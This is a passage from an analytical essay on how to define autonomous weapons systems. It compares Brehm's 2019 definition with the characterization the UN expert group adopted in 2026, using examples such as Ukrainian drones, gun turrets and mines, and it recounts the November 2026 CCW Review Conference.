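The American HARM missile also homes in on radar emissions, but it is not an AWS when a crew fires it at a particular radar they have already identified. Harpy can destroy the same radar using much the same kind of sensor, but it is an AWS because a person has only approved a list of signatures and has not assessed the emissions of that radar.

### Drones in Ukraine

A remotely piloted drone is not an AWS, no matter how much of the flying it does itself. Suppose it takes off, navigates without satellites, avoids a power line and lands without help, but a pilot studies the video and decides on each shot. The drone falls outside the definition because the pilot has evaluated the sensor data and chosen the time and place of each shot. A mine that never moves is still an AWS, because the definition does not depend on how sophisticated a weapon is.

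Jamming has pushed Ukrainian developers to automate the final approach to a target as well as navigation. An operator chooses the target in the video, and software then steers the drone towards it even if the radio link fails. Breaking Defense (2025), a defence news site, gave the length of this final approach as 100 to 1,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, it would last between about 4 and 36 seconds. Most Ukrainian drones still needed a person to steer them all the way to the target. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put under contract in 2024, a researcher could find only 10,000 that definitely used AI guidance, or about 0.5 per cent.

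That share is probably well out of date. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI targeting spread widely to short-range explosive drones from 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Strategist, published by an Australian defence think tank, says that drones such as the Hornet, Darts and RAM-2X now strike Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres away and can lock on to a target for the final approach.

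This software does not make these drones AWS, because the operator still chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls human oversight critical in engagement decisions. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said that what existed was "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

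An operator who loses the link after marking a truck can no longer call off the strike. This does not change the weapon's classification, because the definition depends on whether a person evaluated the target before force was used, not on whether they kept control until the last moment. It matters more how the software responds if the truck disappears behind some trees. A person has evaluated the target if the weapon searches only for that truck and crashes or breaks off when it can't find it, but not if it accepts the next vehicle that looks like a truck.

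Interceptors, which attack other drones, are closer to the boundary. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes one made by the Ukrainian start-up MaXon to attack Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. An operator selects a target and authorises the engagement. The system then guides the interceptor towards the Shahed, identifies it and homes in. If the operator studied a radar track and the interceptor attacks that same object, the system is not an AWS. But the system's own identification step could make it an AWS if the interceptor could attack anything nearby that matched its profile of a Shahed, because the operator might have evaluated data on a different object from the one attacked.

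Another company, SkyFall, says it is testing interceptors that would launch automatically after radar detects an attack. If they work as the company describes and nobody checks the radar data first, they would belong in the same category as Phalanx in automatic mode. However, a maker's account of a system in testing is not evidence that Ukraine is using such a weapon. The strongest reported case of a drone choosing its own target in this war is still that of the Russian drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. That drone would be an AWS if the investigators are right that its operators sent it towards an area rather than a specific target.

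### One weapon in several classes

Whether the Super aEgis II gun turret is an AWS can depend on its mode. According to SIPRI, the revised version has three. In the first, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a manual command to shoot. In the second, the turret fires by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. In the third, it runs unsupervised. The turret can fall outside the definition only in the first mode, and only if the operator looks at the image before firing.

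The manufacturer told SIPRI's sources that every customer had chosen the manual command. If so, nobody had used the turret as an AWS by 2017, seven years after it went on the market. A list of AWS therefore needs to give each weapon's operating mode as well as its product name. The Harop, a relative of Harpy, can attack by itself or under remote control, and the American MK 48 torpedo can follow commands sent through a wire or search with its own sonar.

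A weapon can change class on the way to its target. If the torpedo's wire broke and the torpedo continued toward the submarine its operator had picked, a person would still have evaluated that target. But if it began a new search, the crew and torpedo would become an AWS during the attack. Software changes can have a similar effect over a longer period. The ICRC noted in 2016 that sentry guns that already detected people but waited for permission to fire might need only an upgrade to attack by themselves.

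One objection to classifying weapons by how they are used is that an army could easily escape the category by keeping its guns on manual while inspectors were present and switching them to automatic an hour later. Classifying weapons by their capabilities would close that gap, but it would also give an army less reason to put a person back in front of the screen, because its guns would have the same status either way. Brehm's approach gives armies that incentive, as the rules are meant to, but applying it requires knowing what crews do in combat.

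### When a missile can change its target

A missile that switches targets is harder to classify than one with a mode switch, because the same launch may end in a strike on the target a human evaluated or on one that nobody did. Suppose a pilot locks on to an enemy aircraft and fires. The pilot's evaluation covers the whole flight if the missile is designed to follow only that aircraft. But if the missile is designed to look for another match whenever it loses the first, nobody supervises that search, and a passing airliner might fit the profile.

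A missile of the first kind can also hit the wrong thing, for instance by following a decoy flare, but it would be unreasonable to call a missile an AWS just because an enemy can fool it. A better test is whether the missile could strike something other than the object the person evaluated while working as its designers intended. This test covers a missile programmed to switch to a second aircraft but excludes one that hits the wrong thing only because a decoy made it fail.

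The classification should cover the arrangement as a whole, as with a veto that an operator might or might not use, because users would otherwise not know before launch which rules applied to them. The missile is then an AWS whenever the switching function is on, even if it switches targets only once in a thousand launches. Users who find this too severe could avoid the label by turning the function off.

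Some missiles lock on only after launch, because the target is beyond the seeker's range or out of sight. The United States, in a passage Sari quotes, says that operators generally fire them when they expect the missile to find the intended target. A crew that has tracked one ship in an empty sea can be confident of this, but in a busy strait the missile may lock on to a ferry instead. Sari notes that if the crew widens the settings so that the missile may attack any target of a given class within an area, the missile becomes much like Harpy. There is no precise point at which this happens. The crew's evaluation counts as long as it identifies the particular ship the missile will attack, which it may no longer do if there is an extra ship or a long delay.

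### The objection that the category is too broad

At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, some participants said that a category based on selecting and attacking targets was too broad, particularly for regulation, because it included weapons that states regard as legal. Brehm's definition is open to the same objection. It covers both the anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned, and the shipboard gun that protects sailors from missiles, so a single rule strict enough to forbid the mine could also forbid the gun. SIPRI found automatic air-defence systems in at least 89 countries, so a treaty on the whole category would affect the arsenals of nearly half the world's governments.

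Article 36 replies that the category does not need a single rule. In the November 2019 policy note that Moyes wrote for Article 36, a treaty would cover the broad category but prohibit only systems that use sensors to identify people as targets and systems too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, including those whose target profiles change during use without a commander's approval. Everything else would remain legal, but commanders would have to understand the weapon and its target profile, and limit the area and duration of its use. Stop Killer Robots (2021) set out the same structure in a campaign leaflet.

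Under this scheme, anti-personnel mines and the Super aEgis II on automatic fire would be illegal, while Phalanx, Harpy and the Smart 155 would stay legal under certain conditions. This is a good answer to the claim that a broad category must produce a clumsy rule, because the law can set different rules within one category, as traffic law does for bicycles and lorries.

Moyes also points out in *Target profiles*, his paper for Article 36, that states have already regulated several weapons in the category to different degrees. They have banned some landmines, placed particular duties on the use of naval mines, and limited the number and active life of sensor-fuzed submunitions. Weapons in the category can therefore have different rules. However, states agreed those rules one type of weapon at a time, with a narrow definition for each, which is roughly the approach that critics of a broad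 category want to continue.

The conditions for legal weapons also raise problems. Moyes asks states to consider, among other policies, that human users should set the number of times a system can apply force in one attack. This makes sense for loitering munitions over farmland, but a ship whose crew had set its Phalanx to three engagements would be defenceless against a fourth missile. The proposed ban on complex systems raises a similar problem, because it could cover target profiles produced by machine learning if commanders cannot know what those profiles will match. Read strictly, it might forbid an interceptor that uses a neural network to recognise Shahed drones over empty fields, though few people would consider such a weapon the most urgent danger.

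The two-tier structure makes regulation possible, but Moyes accepts that the obligations would probably need broad wording. Vague obligations would leave governments to judge their own compliance. Negotiators could write exceptions for missile defence or separate rules for land and sea, but each exception would bring back some of the detail the broad category was supposed to avoid.

### What the two-tier reply concedes

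If Phalanx and the anti-personnel mine are both AWS but only the mine deserves a ban, then the mine must deserve it for some reason other than being an AWS. Article 36 accepts this. In its *Key resource*, which introduces a leaflet on treaty structure, it treats the question of which systems in scope are fundamentally unacceptable as still to be decided.

The definition also excludes some cases in which people made terrible mistakes. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and sending a signal on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and already convinced that an attack was coming, mistook it for a combat aircraft and decided to fire. A machine acting on the altitude data alone might have held fire, but the definition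 excludes the ship and its crew because the crew evaluated the sensor data, even though they did it badly.

Anyone who argues that a weapon should be illegal because it is an AWS therefore needs a further reason, such as the danger to civilians or an objection to machines targeting people.

The category is still useful because every weapon it covers leaves its users uncertain about when and where force will land and what the profile will match. That is a good reason to ask Phalanx crews and Harpy users the same questions about what their weapon might hit, even if the answers justify very different rules. A narrower definition meant to cover only objectionable weapons would require negotiators to decide which weapons are objectionable before they had agreed on what they were discussing.

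### The objection that the category is too narrow

Other critics think the definition locates autonomy in the wrong place. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper also from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software will matter more than drones in the next war. It says governments should treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, including the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets. On this view, a definition that excludes a strike because an officer glanced at a recommendation leaves out much of what AI has changed.

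Brehm's definition already covers software that sets off a strike from a distant computer without human evaluation, so that part of the proposal adds nothing. The proposal would add systems whose data a person does evaluate, as officers are supposed to do with systems like Lavender and Maven. Including those systems would cover a real source of danger. But the definition could then also include any bombing in which software had sorted the photographs, and classifying a weapon as autonomous would reveal little about whether a person had judged the target.

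Sari gives a legal reason for distinguishing decision-support systems from AWS. An AWS is a weapon, so the law on weapons applies to it directly. By definition, at least one human decision comes between a decision-support system's output and the use of force. The distinction is useful, though it depends on that decision being more than a formality.

Guyot and Moyes also keep the subjects separate, and propose additional rules for systems that recommend targets, including traceability and public information about any harm. They want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems, a right that would matter little for a naval mine or a shell that detects hot engines. These different remedies justify separate categories better than the idea that one technology is safer than the other.

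## The characterization that states agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report by consensus. Its characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), in paragraph 25, overlaps with Brehm's definition but differs in several ways. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, which was not yet public. AFP dates the agreement to Saturday 5 September, possibly because the Chair had proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock" and carry on.

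The adopted wording of paragraph 25 was not available, so this account relies on earlier drafts and on a statement that the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record hours before the adoption. The United Nations transcript of that statement is automatic and unofficial, so some words may be wrong.

### The four parts of paragraph 25

The paragraph has an opening sentence, which diplomats call the chapeau, and three subparagraphs. Judging by the last drafts and the Chair's statement, they work as follows:

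- **Opening sentence:** a LAWS combines one or more weapons with technological components, and is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human being operating it.
- **Subparagraph A:** a system can still be a LAWS if people designed or programmed the set of potential targets or their characteristics. It is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets.
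- **Subparagraph B:** a system can still be a LAWS if someone uses it in a way that kills nobody, for example to destroy an object.
- **Subparagraph C:** the characterization is without prejudice to future understandings.

The Smart 155, the shell that searches for hot vehicles of a certain shape, appears to meet this description. It can find and strike a vehicle without an operator, and it makes no difference that engineers wrote its target profile or that the tank it hits may be empty. Subparagraph A excludes a missile that an officer locks on to one particular tank.

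The Chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. A system's main function and its designers' purpose are irrelevant. He added that the GGE had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function.

### How the wording changed

The GGE worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the Chair revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from November 2024 and several from 2025, including revisions made on two consecutive days in September 2025 to the section containing the characterization. Varella reports in *Make It or Break It* (2025) that delegates also discussed ICRC wording on the system's critical functions that week.

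By 18 December 2025, the draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks".

Many older definitions, including the American one, require only that a weapon select and engage targets. Adding "identify" narrows the category because a system must now perform all three functions. Suppose an operator marks 12 vehicles in a camera image as enemy tanks, and software then chooses four of them and fires. The software has selected and engaged the targets, but a person has arguably identified them.

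The 2024 drafts joined identifying and selecting with "and/or", so a system that engaged a target had to perform only one of those two functions to be included. That wording would have included the software that chooses among the 12 tanks. But it could also have included a missile that checks a ship's shape before impact after an officer fires it at that particular ship, because the missile identifies a target that a person selected. Requiring all three functions removes this problem, but it gives governments an argument for excluding systems that perform only two.

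The 2024 drafts also referred to a human "user", which the December text changed to "operator". A commander who sets an area and a time limit is ordinarily a user of the weapon, so a government could have argued that setting those limits was an intervention by a user. "Operator" points more clearly to the person at the controls. A later draft, which Sari quotes, narrowed this further to "a human operating the system", which describes an activity rather than a job title. That draft also dropped the phrase about executing the tasks.

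"Functionally integrated" was meant to cover systems whose parts are in different places, such as a drone that films a road and a distant vehicle that fires the missiles. Mexico called the phrase crucial for this reason. The United Kingdom objected that it had no agreed definition, and Australia said the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that only supply information to a LAWS. On 31 August 2026, the Chair replaced the phrase with "operate together" (United Nations, 2026). Brazil and Pakistan accepted the change because they thought the new wording still covered separated components. Bangladesh worried that it would create uncertainty about networks in which each component does a different job.

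Australia's reading seems right for a system like Lavender, which gave officers names but did not fire anything. It is less clearly right for software that sends a target's coordinates straight to a launcher. If no person intervenes between the software and the launcher, the two together fit the opening sentence.

### Whether people must also choose the moment

The December draft had only one sentence about human-set parameters, which stated that a system could still qualify as an autonomous weapon even if a human operator set its target parameters. Without such a sentence, a manufacturer could claim that people had already intervened by writing the target profile, and hardly any weapon would qualify.

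By the summer of 2026 the draft had a second sentence, which excluded systems when people determined the specific target or group of targets. Türkiye's delegate called this sentence "dear to our heart". A legal reason for such an exclusion is that, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues, when an operator has chosen the target in advance, people can complete the whole duty to verify it before deploying the weapon.

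Brazil, Ireland, Pakistan and others thought the exclusion was too broad. Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates and the farther it travels. If an officer assigns a particular truck to a munition that then waits three weeks, the truck may be carrying refugees by the time the munition strikes.

In response, the Chair added the words "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. A system would then have stayed outside the characterization only if people determined both the target and the moment. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Türkiye opposed it because loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles often determine the moment of engagement themselves, so the characterization would cover them even when a person had chosen the target.

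Singapore pointed out that nobody can fix exactly when a missile or torpedo will reach a moving target. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement", while the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Singapore then proposed requiring people only to "take into account" the anticipated circumstances. Brazil rejected that version because a weapon would fall outside the characterization once somebody had picked a target, even if the operators could not predict the circumstances of the strike.

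Belgium and Nigeria had the opposite worry, that mentioning the moment would exclude more weapons. That would happen if choosing the moment were enough by itself, but the draft joined the two conditions with "and". Türkiye and Pakistan were therefore right that the addition would make the exclusion harder to use, though they disagreed about whether that was desirable.

The Chair's statement before the adoption does not mention the moment, timing or circumstances of an engagement, so it does not show how the GGE resolved this dispute. If the final text only requires people to choose the target, the munition that waits three weeks for one truck is not a LAWS. But under Brehm's definition, the munition and its users together are an AWS if the munition has to search for the truck again.

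### The dispute over "lethal"

The word "lethal" has been in the title of the talks since 2014, but the delegations never agreed on its purpose. On 31 August 2026 the Chair proposed saying that a system engages a target "with lethal force". He told Panama's delegate that he needed the phrase to get consensus.

Opponents argued that lethality does not determine what IHL protects. Panama's delegate said that a civilian attacked by an autonomous weapon might lose a limb and survive, and asked whether the weapon would then fall outside the text. Switzerland said that its concerns about autonomous weapons applied to attacks on objects as well as people, and asked what the phrase was supposed to exclude. Denmark noted that the rules on means and methods of warfare contain no test of lethality. The next morning, Belgium gave cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons as examples of what the phrase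 might leave out, and added that accepting "lethal" in the characterization at all had already been a major concession (United Nations, 2026).

Supporters relied mainly on the GGE's mandate, which concerns lethal systems. Russia wanted the text to stay within that mandate and preferred "lethal consequences" to "lethal force". Greece called lethality a crucial element. Some had complained that IHL does not define lethal force. Ukraine's delegate replied that IHL does not define even "violence", and that lawyers interpret such terms case by case.

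China wanted a much stricter test, limited to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued that a system that marks or illuminates targets on a battlefield should not count as a LAWS just because it might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill somebody. The Chair replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, and cited an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun that proved very effective against tanks.

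The mandate is a weak reason to exclude particular weapons. As Norway pointed out, it uses the term LAWS without defining it, so the GGE was free to define it. The argument from IHL also has a limit. France's delegate observed that a weapon outside the characterization is still subject to IHL, so leaving it out would not make its use lawful. But it would exempt the weapon from any additional rules that a later instrument applied to LAWS.

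The solution keeps "lethal" in the name but bases the characterization on what a system is capable of doing. Under subparagraph B, non-lethal uses do not exclude a system. The Republic of Korea's delegate said that a system capable of lethal force would remain a LAWS even if a particular use killed nobody. Pakistan was willing to consider the phrase on similar terms, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had fired.

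Several delegations, including Switzerland, Brazil and Canada, would have accepted "with force" without "lethal", and the United States said it was open to such wording. The Chair later remarked that "is capable of" applies to the manner of engagement, which suggests that some reference to force remained in the text but does not show which one.

The package leaves out fewer weapons than one might expect from either side's arguments. The Phalanx gun shoots at missiles, but its 20-millimetre rounds can kill a person, as can the warheads of most interceptors. The doubtful cases are systems that cannot kill, such as a drone that catches other drones in a net. Senegal asked whether autonomous systems without lethal force should be excluded. The Chair answered that subparagraph B includes systems that damage objects or cause injury.

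That answer goes further than the December wording of subparagraph B, which applies to "a LAWS" that someone uses without causing death. This wording assumes that the system is already a LAWS, so if the opening sentence requires lethal force, subparagraph B would not bring in a system that lacks it. The Chair's statement before the adoption supports a broad reading, because it treats subparagraph B as concerning effects and includes any system with the capability mentioned in the opening sentence. But a government that wanted to exclude the net-carrying drone could argue that the drone lacks that capability.

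Brehm's definition avoids most of this dispute because it covers "kinetic or other force", whether or not anyone could die. But it requires a decision to attack, so a system that only disrupts a signal may still fall outside it.

### Capability against use

Delegates spent almost as much time on "can" as on "lethal". The draft of 31 August described components operating together "to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland objected that "to" might refer to the designers' intentions instead of the system's potential effects. The United Kingdom and many others asked for "can". Israel and Greece preferred "to", which Israel said linked the components more clearly to the functions that characterize the system. The final text uses "is capable of", which, like "can", refers to capability.

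Brehm's definition describes how people use force in an attack. Its difference from the states' characterization is clearest for the Super aEgis II, a gun turret that can fire automatically or wait for an operator's command. The entries in this table are interpretations of the two texts.

| Situation | Brehm, 2019 | Paragraph 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The turret is in a warehouse with automatic fire installed | Not an AWS: nobody is using force | A LAWS: it is capable of firing by itself |
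| Its crew leaves it on automatic fire and nobody checks the images | AWS | LAWS |
| An operator studies each image and then fires | Not an AWS | A LAWS by capability, but subparagraph A may exclude it for this attack |
| The manufacturer permanently removes automatic fire | Not an AWS if the operator studies each image | Not a LAWS |

The difference is clearest while the turret is still in a warehouse. A government that buys it could ask lawyers to review it as a LAWS before any soldier uses it. The GGE's December draft called for legal reviews during a weapon's development and acquisition, and such duties are much easier to apply if officials can classify the weapon before anyone uses it.

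Manual fire is harder to classify. The Chair said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", which would make the turret a LAWS even while the operator picks every target. Yet subparagraph A excludes a system *when* the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target. People have those roles only in a particular attack, so the exclusion has to depend partly on how the system is used. Czechia's delegate had similarly argued that states should consider the functions people perform in a particular operation as well as the system's technical architecture.

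The most sensible reading is that the turret is in general a LAWS because of what it can do, but subparagraph A excludes it from the characterization for attacks in which people choose the target. On that reading, the two definitions often give the same result for a particular engagement but different results for the turret as a product.

The boundary of capability is also unclear. A turret that needs a new part before it can fire automatically is not capable of doing so today. If it needs only a software setting that the manufacturer can unlock remotely, it arguably is. Brehm's definition avoids this difficulty, but it requires knowing what the crew did.

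### "Without intervention" and "without human evaluation"

The two phrases for the missing human step can give opposite results. An operator who sees only a label such as "enemy truck" and approves it has intervened without evaluating the sensor data. A missile that cannot launch without that approval therefore probably falls outside paragraph 25, as it does outside the American and ICRC definitions. However, the crew and missile together can still be an AWS under Brehm's definition.

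The same split can arise when people know the target well. A scout sees a tank behind a barn with the naked eye and describes it over the radio, and an officer orders a munition to attack that tank. The munition searches the farm, finds the tank and strikes it. People have determined the specific target, so subparagraph A probably excludes the munition. But nobody has looked at any sensor data, so Brehm's definition, read literally, would make the munition an AWS.

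The second result is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a scout with a good view may know far more about the tank than someone looking at a blurred thermal image. Brehm's phrase works best where sensors are the only source of information about the target. The GGE's exclusion handles the scout's case better, but it depends on the munition finding the tank that the scout meant. If there are two tanks on the farm, the officer's choice does not determine which one the munition will strike.

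There is less disagreement about a weapon whose operator can stop it but never does. A gun that would fire with nobody watching can engage without intervention, so it fits paragraph 25 even when someone is watching, unless people have chosen the target. It is also an AWS under the reading of Brehm's definition that considers the arrangement as a whole.

In *Target profiles*, Moyes wrote that the process from sensor to force takes place "without human engagement". This third phrase is broader than the other two because it could mean that nobody looks, that nobody acts, or both.

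Here are the two definitions side by side:

| Element | Brehm, 2019 | Paragraph 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the label applies to | People and machines together | Weapons and technological components |
| Human decision to attack | Part of the definition | Mentioned only through the people in the exclusion |
| Sensors and algorithms | Named | Covered by "technological components" |
| Target profile | Encoded in advance | Human-set characteristics do not exclude a system |
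| Time and place of force | People have not stipulated them | Disputed in the drafts |
| Missing human step | Evaluation of the sensor data | Intervention by a person operating the system |
| Type of force | Kinetic or other | Probably a capacity for lethal force, though uses need not be lethal |
| Basis of classification | How people use force | What the system is capable of doing |

In the row on target profiles, paragraph 25 has the advantage of covering a weapon that builds its own profile during an attack. Brehm's term "pre-encoded" would exclude such a weapon if read strictly.

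Mines are harder to classify under paragraph 25. The person who lays a mine doesn't choose the vehicle or soldier that sets it off, so subparagraph A cannot exclude it. A simple mine falls outside the characterization only if reacting to pressure does not count as identifying and selecting a target. The United Kingdom mentioned mines when it warned against covering existing munitions. Its proposed change to the exclusion would not have settled whether mines are covered, because the exclusion applies only when people have chosen a target.

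Defensive systems cause a similar problem. Czechia asked the GGE to avoid wording that would automatically include missile defences and systems that protect vehicles from rockets. The December version of subparagraph C mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future, which suggests that the characterization as written could cover such systems. The capability test makes that more likely, since these systems can detect and intercept a missile by themselves.

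### What the agreement commits states to

Paragraph 25 is a working characterization and does not ban anything. The GGE's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and France reminded delegates in the final week that they were not negotiating a treaty. Türkiye said for the record that it regarded the paragraph as descriptive. A government can therefore accept it for the talks and argue for a different definition in a later agreement.

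The characterization still matters because the other elements refer to LAWS. The December draft would have prohibited using LAWS whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and it listed measures such as restricting the area and duration of an operation. If states turn elements like these into binding rules, the characterization could determine which weapons the rules cover. That helps explain why paragraph 25 was one of the last parts that states settled. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the Chair presented a revised draft report on 3 September but asked delegates not to discuss the paragraph yet because it might still change.

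The ICRC wanted to keep the draft elements and add to them. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended that a binding instrument prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restrict all others to targets that are military objectives by nature. These proposals concern what people may do with weapons that meet the characterization, so they do not require a narrower one.

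### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide, among other things, what should follow. Four days earlier, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had jointly appealed for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the text of that appeal, repeats the organisation's 2025 description of AWS, which mentions sensors, though paragraph 25 apparently does not.

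NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, states instead agreed on a two-year process in which a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

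Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate" and that the participants agreed on "develop" instead. RTS also reported that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays The Guardian, reports that Russia actively obstructed stricter limits and drew out the talks at the conference, while the United States did not support binding rules. Russia had been more accommodating about the characterization on 31 August, when it offered to accept "operate together" and to work with a reference to lethal force.

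The American delegation had explained part of its reasoning at the September session, saying that control and human judgment help armed forces follow IHL but are not legal standards and should not become them. A state can hold that position and still agree on which weapons are LAWS, but the position is much harder to reconcile with a treaty that requires a certain level of human control.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

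Both descriptions of the outcome are fair. The experts are now to develop an instrument and not just its elements, but no state has promised to be bound by the result. The CCW still works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol in 2028, however many states support it.
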